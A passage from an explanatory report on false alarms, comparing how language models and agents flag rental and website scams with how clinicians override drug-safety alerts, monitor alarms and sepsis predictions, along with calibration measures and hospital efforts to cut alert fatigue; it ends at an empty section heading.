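Renting a home online is a good test of false alarms, because honest landlords also ask strangers for deposits, documents and application fees. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, wrote 300 artificial conversations between a renter and a contact. They started with 20 rental settings and made 15 versions of each. In three of the 15 the offer is legitimate, and in the other twelve one of four things is wrong:

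- The contact is not who they claim to be, or has no authority to act for the landlord or company.
- The contact may be a real person with a real job, but has no control over this particular home.
- The contact has not provided enough independent evidence to justify going ahead.
- The contact and the home are genuine, but the renter is told to send money or documents through an unauthorised channel.

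The legitimate offer and each of the four problems appear in three tones (openly suspicious, neutral and reassuring), making 15 versions. This shows whether a model responds to what is wrong or to alarming language.

The models read each conversation in up to five steps. At each step they chose whether the renter should continue, verify something, heed a warning or stop, and named the problem, if any. The researchers counted every choice except "continue" as an intervention, so a false positive here could be as mild as a suggestion to check a detail.

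| Model | Scams in which it intervened (of 240) | Legitimate cases in which it intervened (of 60) | Scam interventions that named the right problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | none to count |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (24.2%) | 19 (31.7%) | 28 of 58 (48%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 120 (50.0%) | 1 (1.7%) | 107 of 120 (89%) |
| GPT-4o | 133 (55.4%) | 12 (20.0%) | 82 of 133 (62%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 (96.3%) | 1 (1.7%) | 195 of 231 (84%) |

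Llama 3.1 8B intervened more often in legitimate cases than in scams, so a warning from it would be weak evidence that the case was legitimate. It also responded to tone, intervening in 17.5% of the neutrally worded scams and 32.5% of the openly suspicious ones. Qwen2.5-7B had no false positives because it never intervened.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the five models, caught nearly every scam with few false alarms, though only in artificial conversations with fixed scripts. It always intervened before the contact asked for documents or money. Newer models have since replaced it, and the other four date from 2024 and 2025, so the low scores at the top of the table don't show what current systems can do. The 60 legitimate cases share only 20 settings, so the margin of error is wide. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

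Claude named the wrong problem in 36 of its 231 interventions. Of these errors, 35 came from one kind of fraud, in which the contact has no control over the home. Claude intervened 51 times in such cases and identified the problem 16 times. GPT-4o intervened in 15 cases of this kind and never named the right problem.

People act on the reason for a warning as well as on the warning itself. Suppose an assistant warns a renter that an agent may be an imposter. The renter looks up the agent, finds a real person at a real company, concludes the warning was a false alarm, and sends the deposit. But the agent has nothing to do with the flat. A vaguer warning, or one that advised checking who manages the property, would have served the renter better.

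A model can also take the right action but give the wrong diagnosis. When GPT-4o was given each finished conversation all at once, it let all 60 legitimate cases continue, so its false-positive rate measured by actions was zero. But it also named a problem in every one of those cases, and an app that displayed these diagnoses would have raised doubts about every honest landlord in the set.

### What a little more caution costs

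In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as agents that browse and pay on a user's behalf. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones so that the agents could use them safely, then gave the agents ordinary tasks such as booking a rental.

Depending on the model, the agents went through with the scam in 11% to 35% of the tasks on scam sites. When the researchers asked the same models directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites. They wrongly labelled 0% to 9% of the legitimate sites as scams, or at most five of 53. The models could recognise most of the scams but often didn't act on this when they had another task. This matters for any assistant that is supposed to notice fraud while handling a user's messages.

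The researchers then added one sentence to the task, telling the agent that some websites may be scams and that it should check before paying or sharing details. Across the three models they tried this on, the detection rate rose by 25 percentage points and the share of tasks in which the scam succeeded fell by 24 points. On the legitimate sites, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 3 points.

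That is a very good tradeoff if the agent often encounters scams. But if only one site in a thousand were a scam, the added sentence would leave about 120 legitimate tasks unfinished for every extra scam detected. The 3-point drop in completed legitimate tasks is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 53 legitimate sites. It was measured on an AI agent, so it doesn't show how a person would respond to the same sentence.

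Some of the extra detections may also be vague, because Wu and colleagues counted any warning that a site was suspicious, whether or not the agent had identified the fraud. In the main experiment, 817 of the 1,700 detections came before the decisive evidence appeared on screen. Some agents may have noticed a real early clue, but others may just have been wary. Real scam sites may also be harder to detect, since the researchers made sure that a sign of the fraud was visible before the agent paid, and on real sites it often shows only afterwards.

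### Measuring whether the probabilities are right

An error rate describes a detector at one threshold. Checking its calibration means looking at the probabilities themselves. The usual method is to group items with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share that turned out to be scams. Suppose a detector has scored 1,000 messages, of which 230 are scams:

| Average score in the group | Messages | Actual scams | Share that are scams | Gap |
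|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 5 points |
| 50% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 20 points |
| 90% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the actual share of scams on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated detector, every point lies on the diagonal. Here all three points lie below it, so the detector overestimates the chance of a scam.

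Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (messages in the group / all messages) × |share that are scams − average score|

In the example this is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 11 percentage points. Zero would be perfect.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that ECE can be zero for a model that reports the same confidence every time. This is the perfectly calibrated but useless case described earlier, which here would mean a score of 23% for all 1,000 messages. The Brier score penalizes such a model. It is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the outcome, counting a scam as 1 and a legitimate message as 0, and lower is better. The detector in the table gets 0.130, and the one that always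 answers 23% gets 0.177.

The ECE can also hide false alarms when scams are rare. Suppose a detector correctly gives 99,000 calls a score near zero and gives another 1,000 a score of 90%, though only 80 of those are scams. The gap among the flagged calls is 82 points, but they make up just 1% of the total, so the ECE is only about 0.8 points even though 92% of the warnings are false. Evaluations of warning systems should therefore report the calibration of high scores separately. One option is the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group.

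A developer can often correct bad probabilities without retraining the model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods, including histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of scams previously observed at that score. The detector in the table would then report 70% where it used to report 90%, which cuts its ECE on those messages to zero and its Brier score to about 0.113. The other common methods, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, fit a smooth curve instead. All of them need labelled examples with a realistic mix of scams and legitimate items, because a 90% score that is accurate when half the items are scams should be below 1% when one call in a thousand is a scam.

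### What language models say about their own confidence

A chatbot can state how sure it is, but the number tends to be too high. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models are systematically overconfident, and that the training that turns them into helpful assistants pushes their stated confidence closer to certainty. The paper also describes a partial remedy that uses information in a model's internal activity about whether its answer is right. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that signal made calibration four to seven times better. This requires access to the model's internals, which an app that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

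More accurate models are not always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence in their answers and graded them with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a random guesser who reported chance-level confidence.

There is much less evidence about calibration on scams than on general questions. Most of the scam studies above asked the models for a label or an action, so they have no probabilities to check. Research on phishing email has begun to address this. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), which compares language models with a model designed to return probabilities instead of prose, argues for testing whether the reported confidence is informative as well as whether the verdict is correct. The *Trustworthiness Calibration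 Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) combines three measures into one index. Half of the weight goes to ECE, and the rest to whether the model gives the same verdict after the email is rephrased and whether its performance is stable across repeated runs. The separate figures would be more useful than the index for setting a warning threshold, since consistency could offset poor calibration in the combined score.

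The "uncertain" label in the test by Topcuoglu and colleagues provides indirect evidence. With the simple prompt, o1 used it for only 23% of the messages that the annotators had found impossible to decide, and Llama 3 8B for only 4%. The models gave most of these messages a definite verdict that the text could not support. Instructions also changed how often models used the label, sometimes too much. When the researchers told Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models, to write out the case for and against a scam first, it labelled 97% of the undecidable messages uncertain but recognised only 10% of the scams.

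## Why do clinicians override most of the alerts they see?

Clinicians override most alerts mainly because the alerts are wrong or repeat what the clinician already knows. At many hospitals, doctors dismiss around nine in ten drug-safety alerts. Reviewers who checked these overrides against patients' records have sometimes agreed with nearly all of them and sometimes with almost none. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are bad, that clinicians are missing real dangers, or both.

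Hospitals have used automated warnings for decades and recorded how people responded, which makes them the best source of long-term evidence on false alarms. The comparison with scam warnings is limited because doctors are trained to judge alerts and often know more about the patient than the software does. Someone on the phone with a fake bank employee has neither advantage, and the caller wants them to dismiss the warning.

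### How prescribing alerts and monitor alarms work

When a doctor enters a prescription on a computer, software checks it against the patient's record and a database of drug rules. It shows an alert if the dose looks too high, the patient already takes the same drug, or the new drug clashes with another drug or a recorded allergy. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the alert by confirming the order anyway. The software usually applies fixed rules and doesn't estimate a probability, so the number of alerts depends on how broad the rules are and how accurate the record is.

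*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018), a review of 69 articles, found that broad rules and inaccurate records both cause trouble with allergy alerts. The rules often cover whole families of related drugs, including some that are unlikely to cause a reaction. The records are inaccurate partly because staff sometimes list an ordinary side effect as an allergy. In one group of patients whose skin tests had shown no penicillin allergy, 55 came back within a year, and staff put the allergy back on the records of 20 of them.

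Bedside monitors in intensive care continuously measure heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and an alarm goes off when a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds. Separate software checks for abnormal heart rhythms, and technical alarms report problems such as a loose sensor. A patient brushing their teeth can set off one of the most serious rhythm alarms, which sound until someone silences them.

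### How often clinicians override alerts

In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), van der Sijs recalls leading the introduction of prescribing software at a university hospital in Rotterdam and hearing complaints that it produced too many useless alerts. Doctors admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading the alerts. The complaints led to a review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), which reported that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, a range that later papers repeat.

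That range describes particular kinds of alert, not hospitals' overall rates. The 49% seems to come from a Boston hospital where doctors overrode about half of the alerts for definite drug allergies at first and about three-quarters five years later. The 96% is for drug-interaction alerts of medium severity in Boston primary care. Some figures in the review fall outside the range. At a hospital in Birmingham, doctors overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose alerts, compared with 85% of the most serious interaction alerts.

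Fatigue alone would not explain why doctors respond so much more to one kind of alert than another. A more likely reason is that an extreme dose is often a slip the doctor is glad to correct, while a doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs may have done so on purpose.

Later studies found rates at the upper end of the range. In the larger studies of drug allergies that Légat and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 81% and 91% of alerts, and two studies that followed the same institutions for years found that the rate rose. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

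*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reported a lower rate in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. Over 18 months, doctors there received 102,887 alerts, about 14 for every 100 orders, and overrode 64%. The alerts appear as a line of text in the order form, so doctors can carry on without clicking anything. This design may explain the lower rate, but the study had no comparison group. The researchers counted an override whenever a doctor completed the order unchanged, so the 64% includes alerts that nobody noticed.

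Doctors in Seoul overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent. Trainee doctors overrode 64%, compared with 56% for senior faculty. Neither stress nor expertise seems to be the main cause of the overrides, since stress should have led to the highest rate for the sickest patients and expertise to the highest rate among senior doctors.

### Which overrides are mistakes?

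Van der Sijs and colleagues argue that an override is a problem only when it is unjustified. A doctor may have good reason to go ahead, for example if the patient has taken both drugs together for years, or if the benefit outweighs the risk and a blood test will catch any trouble. An override is a mistake if the doctor ignored the alert, misunderstood it or clicked the wrong button. Obeying an alert can also be a mistake, as when a false alert causes a doctor to cancel a drug that the patient needs.

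They also distinguish appropriate alerts from useful ones. An alert about a drug that can damage the kidneys may be correct, but a kidney specialist who prescribes it every week learns nothing from it. A correct scam warning could be just as useless to a user who has already spotted the scam and is deliberately keeping the caller talking.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In many of these studies, clinicians or pharmacists judged the overrides against published guidelines and patients' charts. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. It was usually high for allergy alerts (63% to 100%) but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

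One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient care from 2009 to 2011 and shows why the override rate alone is a poor guide. The last column of the table below multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that the reviewers rejected.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
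| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode alerts about allergies and kidney function at almost the same rate. Reviewers mostly agreed with the doctors about the allergy alerts, which suggests that those alerts need fixing, but thought the doctors should have followed most of the kidney alerts.

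These judgements depend on the reviewers' criteria, which each research team wrote for itself. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but their shared standard could still be wrong. Some accepted "will monitor" as a good reason for an override, which is safe only if someone does the monitoring. Different standards probably explain part of the very wide range for drug interactions.

It is also unclear how often overrides hurt patients. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked for harm and report that inappropriate overrides increased it in all five. But an earlier review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which covers two of the same studies, suggests less harm. Patients had adverse drug events after 2.5% of the overrides in one study and 6% in the other, but the researchers judged that heeding the alert could have prevented harm in 0.8% of the overrides in the first study and none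 in the second. A low rate of harm can still matter when a hospital produces tens of thousands of alerts, and doctors who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss the rare one that would have prevented a death.

Scam warnings have the same measurement problem, because victims who trust the caller and users who correctly reject a false alarm both tap "Not a scam." Telling them apart requires finding out what happened afterward.

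### Overload or desensitisation?

People usually attribute high override rates to "alert fatigue", but researchers use the term for two different processes. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much information and have too little time or attention to pick out the alerts that matter. Uninformative alerts make this worse. The other is desensitisation, or habituation, in which people respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. Cutting useless alerts and simplifying the work may help with overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look may help with desensitisation.

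Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered about 431,000 visits from January 2010 to June 2013. They included 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies and 1,266,325 clinical reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine or order a cholesterol test for a patient with diabetes. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year.

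Clinicians accepted about 19% of the reminders, where accepting meant clicking "accept" or opening the suggested order. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, a rate too low to show much about what reduces acceptance, so the main results concern the reminders.

To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians on three things:

- The amount of work, measured by the number of patients and visits a year.
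- The complexity of the work, measured mainly by the number of alerts per visit and how many illnesses the patients had.
- The share of alerts that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had received the same alert for the same patient that year. The researchers could not check more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats, and acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in that share. The number of patients and the number of visits made no difference to acceptance.

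A 30% drop is large enough for an extra reminder to reduce the total number accepted. A clinician who gets three reminders a visit and accepts 20% of them accepts an average of 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder cuts the acceptance rate to 14%, the average falls to 0.56.

That calculation assumes that the extra reminders lower acceptance, which the study can't establish because it only observed what clinicians did. Low acceptance may also cause some of the extra reminders. Giving the flu vaccine stops the reminder, but a clinician who ignores it will probably see it again at the next visit, which would produce both more repeats and more reminders per visit.

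Clinicians may also have good reason to override repeated alerts. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to change that decision when renewing the prescription.

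The finding that workload didn't matter is weaker than it sounds. Patients and visits per year measure how much a clinician works but not how rushed they are at a given moment, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

To test for desensitisation, the researchers looked for newly introduced reminders that clinicians accepted often in the first months and less often later. Only six reminders were new enough and common enough to include, and only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a decline. The researchers thought this decline came from patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

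Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. These clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have become desensitised before the study began. An earlier randomised trial, which Ancker and colleagues cite, studied alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Clinicians may also be responding sensibly to a low rate of useful alerts. If experience has taught them that one alert in ten is worth acting on, they may act on about one in ten, a habit psychologists call probability matching. Experiments that vary the false-alarm rate, covered in a later section, can test this better than hospital records.

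The explanation matters for phones because a scam detector is unlikely to produce anything like 5,000 alerts a year. The earlier example produced about 36 false alarms a year. Overload is therefore a smaller worry for scam warnings, unless many apps start sending their own. But users could learn that most warnings are wrong, however few they receive.

### Alarms at the bedside

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. Monitors on the 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, because the hospital had restricted sound to the alarms it considered important, but 381,560 were audible. That is an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

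Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms of six kinds, all for heart rhythms that the hospital considered important enough for an audible alarm. They looked at the heart's electrical signal from several angles, called leads, and at blood pressure and oxygen where available. Pairs of them agreed on 95% of the alarms they both rated. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The rate varied from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat, and was 67% for a stopped heart.

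One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most leads, produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses judged. That could have distorted the result, but not by enough to change its meaning, because even if every alarm from that patient was false, about 80% of the rest were false too.

Many of the true alarms were of no use either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that guidelines recommend treating only if it lasts at least 30 seconds or causes symptoms. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 alarms for it were true, but only 12 of those episodes lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, so waiting 30 seconds to sound the alarm would be dangerous. Drew and colleagues suggest waiting ten seconds, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms.

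The settings caused many of the unnecessary alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor sounded or displayed 211 alarms an hour for six days. The monitors also made poor use of the data they collected. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a clear heartbeat.

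The study found no sign that the monitors missed emergencies. All 17 patients who had a cardiac or respiratory arrest had set off multiple alarms beforehand. But an alarm helps only if someone notices it and acts. Drew and colleagues describe a death, reported in the press in 2010, in which several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before a patient's cardiac arrest and no one on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

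### An AI predictor: the Epic sepsis model

Prescribing alerts follow rules, and most monitor alarms sound when a reading crosses a set limit. Newer hospital systems estimate probabilities from data, as scam detectors do. The best known is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so a good early warning would be valuable. Epic Systems, a large American maker of health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

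In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

By these figures, about 840 of the 6,971 flagged stays involved sepsis, so 12% of the warnings were correct. The false-positive rate was about 17% and the sensitivity was 33%, so an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis. Many of the correct alerts also came too late to help, since only 183 of the patients the model identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

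Epic had reported better accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives one reason for the difference. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. So the choice of labels can change an error rate even for a disease, as it can for manipulation.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. The new version beat the old one at all four participating health systems, across 227,091 hospital and emergency visits (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The researchers set the threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

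| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed for an alert (0 to 100) | Flagged visits that were sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At the same sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the old version's warnings were correct. The new version roughly doubled that share, but at least three-quarters of its warnings were still false. MetroHealth had the best AUC but not the most reliable alerts, because sepsis was rarest there. The same score also indicated different levels of risk at different hospitals, so a threshold that worked in Ohio would have missed many cases in Michigan.

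Counting every alert instead of every flagged visit makes the burden look worse. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the hospitals were already using the alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help the case meet the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

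By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A better scam detector will likewise not help people whose phones no longer get updates.

### Why vendors over-alert

A company that makes prescribing software risks more by omitting an alert than by showing a needless one. If its software fails to warn of a fatal drug interaction, there is an identifiable victim and perhaps a lawsuit. Nobody sues over a needless alert, which takes a doctor a few seconds to dismiss. If the doctor overrides a correct alert, the log records the warning, which shifts blame towards the doctor. The hospital faces similar pressure when it decides which alerts to switch off.

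This argument rests on incentives, and direct evidence of how vendors weigh lawsuits is scarce, but some design choices fit it. The American standard for heart monitors tells manufacturers to ignore electrical waves below a certain size, so that a monitor won't miss a stopped heart by mistaking faint leftover activity for a heartbeat. According to Drew and colleagues, manufacturers choose a cut-off more than three times as high, so monitors overlook weak but real heartbeats and sound an alarm for a stopped heart. The patient who produced almost half of the judged alarms had weak signals of this kind.

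Good intentions can have the same effect as fear of blame, because almost any alert looks worthwhile by itself. Suppose an alert takes ten seconds to read and prevents one serious injury in every 1,000 appearances. Doctors would spend less than three hours reading it for each injury prevented, which most people would consider time well spent. But this calculation leaves out the attention that the new alert takes from all the others, and the people affected had no say in adding it.

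Alerts are also harder to remove than to add. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked clinicians which common alerts the whole hospital could do without. Differences in what doctors knew and in how closely each ward monitored its patients complicated the answers. An alert that is useless to a heart specialist might save a surgeon's patient, so whoever is responsible is safer leaving it on.

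Phone makers currently face a different incentive. A doctor usually can't turn off the hospital's software, but a user annoyed by false scam warnings can turn off the feature or buy another phone. That may help explain why Google prefers to warn only when it has little doubt. If courts or regulators held companies responsible for scams their detectors missed but didn't penalize false alarms, scam warnings could become so frequent that users dismiss most of them, as clinicians do with prescribing alerts.

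## What has reduced alert fatigue in hospitals and control rooms?

Hospitals have cut alerts by between a third and nine-tenths by switching off the least useful ones, interrupting doctors only for serious dangers, and adding a short delay before monitors sound. People's response to the remaining alerts improved much less in the projects that measured it. Few projects checked whether patients were harmed because an alert was missing. Without that check, a fall in the number of alerts proves little, because switching off the whole system would reduce the number even more.

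### Switching off whole types of alert

One argument for switching off weak alerts is that clinicians will pay more attention to the rest. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, tested this in January 2014 by turning off its prescribing software's pop-up alerts for drug interactions of intermediate risk. The software had shown these in the same window and font as alerts about severe interactions, allergies and duplicate drugs.

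*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before these alerts were removed with the five months after. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, or about 22,000 fewer orders with alerts. Clinicians accepted 7.4% of alerts afterwards, up from 5.3%.

That rise may not reflect any change in behaviour. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 2.1% of the interaction alerts before and 3.9% after, but the earlier figure includes both intermediate and severe alerts. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced exactly this rise. The alerts that the hospital left unchanged are a better test. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4%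 to 17.9%, so there was no sign that clinicians had shifted their attention to these alerts.

The number of interaction alerts that clinicians accepted also fell, from 398 to 175. Some of the 223 lost acceptances may have been worthwhile corrections, but the study did not measure harm to patients.

A Japanese university hospital removed two unpopular alerts and checked what doctors prescribed afterwards. One alert told doctors that a drug was "powerful", and the other that a prescription listed seven or more drugs, which reduced the hospital's reimbursement. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, estimated that removing the alerts prevented about 13,000 interruptions a month. Doctors did not prescribe more of the powerful drugs. Prescriptions for seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, which suggests that the second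 alert had prevented some of them even though doctors disliked it. The researchers saw no harm to patients from the change.

Choosing alerts for a particular ward may work better. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes an intensive care project that kept only the drug interaction alerts relevant to that setting. The number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. This is stronger evidence than a count of alerts because it concerns what patients were given.

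### Interrupting only for the gravest dangers

Instead of deleting an alert, a hospital can show it more quietly. Paterno (2006), in *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, describes how Partners HealthCare in Boston did this from 2001, with three levels:

- Level 1 covers a very small number of life-threatening pairs, such as sildenafil (Viagra) with nitrate heart drugs. The doctor has to drop one of the two before going on.
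- Level 2 interrupts the doctor, who can override the alert but has to give a reason.
- Level 3 appears as text on the prescribing screen and needs no response.

In one year, doctors at 31 primary-care practices received 16,603 drug interaction alerts. Of these, 77% were level 3, and only 73 alerts were level 1. Doctors accepted 46% of the level 2 alerts, which is a high rate for prescribing software.

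Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same checking service. One ranked its alerts by severity, and the other showed them all the same way. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, they complied with 100% and 34%, respectively.

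The 100% compliance rate doesn't measure attention, because the software left doctors no choice. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, since doctors complied with 29% of them at the hospital that ranked alerts and 10% at the one that didn't. But the two hospitals had different doctors and patients, and because the study compared them over the same year, some of the gap may predate the ranking. Higher compliance also doesn't necessarily mean greater safety. A forced stop blocks the occasional doctor who has a good reason to continue, so Partners used it sparingly.

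### Short delays and wider limits

A short delay before an alarm sounds can prevent alerts for readings that stray just past their limits and soon recover. The benefit depends on which vital sign is monitored. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated that ten extra seconds of delay could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms, but only 11% of low-blood-pressure alarms.

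McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, tried alarm delays and wider alarm limits at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The babies were on supplemental oxygen, and staff aimed to keep their blood oxygen between 90% and 95%. The team watched the ward for an hour and saw 131 low-priority oxygen alarms stop on their own, three of which had required staff to act. The team then changed the settings in steps and recorded 30 patient-days of data at each step.

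| Alarm limits | Delay before a low-oxygen alarm | Sensor | Self-resolving alarms per patient per hour | Time in target range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–95% | 10 seconds | old | 14 | 50% |
| 88–97% | 10 seconds | old | 10 | 47% |
| 88–97% | 10 seconds | new | 8 | 54% |
| 88–97% | 20 seconds | old | 6 | 49% |
| 88–97% | 20 seconds | new | 8 | 51% |
| 86–97% | 20 seconds | new | 5 | 50% |

In the last step, the team also lengthened the delay for high readings to 20 seconds. The steps are not perfectly comparable because the babies differed between them, which may be why the new sensor seems to help in one comparison and hurt in another. Alarms still fell by about two-thirds, and the babies spent as much time in the target range as before. Time in range does not measure injury, but it would probably have dropped if nurses had been missing many real problems.

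Staff did not trust the alarms any more than before the project. The share who agreed that frequent alarms reduce trust and lead people to ignore them went from 84% to 91%, a difference that could easily be chance. At five alarms an hour, one kind of alarm still sounded 120 times a day for each baby.

Boston Medical Center got a larger reduction, mainly by changing how it classified alarms. *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, from the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, describes a six-week trial on a heart ward. Alarms for a fast or slow heartbeat had counted as warnings, which stopped by themselves once the reading returned to normal. Nurses often waited for that instead of dealing with the cause, so the alarm soon sounded again.

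The hospital decided that every audible alarm had to call for immediate action. It turned some warnings into silent messages on the screen and raised others to crisis level, where they kept sounding until a nurse came. The nurse then had to treat the patient or, if the alarm was needless, adjust its limits with a second nurse's agreement. The hospital also lowered the default low heart-rate limit from 50 to 45 beats a minute, raised the high limit from 120 to 130, and replaced the electrodes daily. Audible alarms fell from nearly 90,000 a week to under 10,000.

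ECRI reports no negative effect on patient safety but gives no figures for it, and six weeks on one ward is too short to reveal a rare disaster. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine intensive care studies and found that researchers rarely assessed what happened to patients. In one of the nine, alarms increased after nurses tailored the limits to each patient. In another project, changing the default settings and training the nurses did not improve alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*). *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it is still uncertain whether improvements last.

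### Using the patient's history

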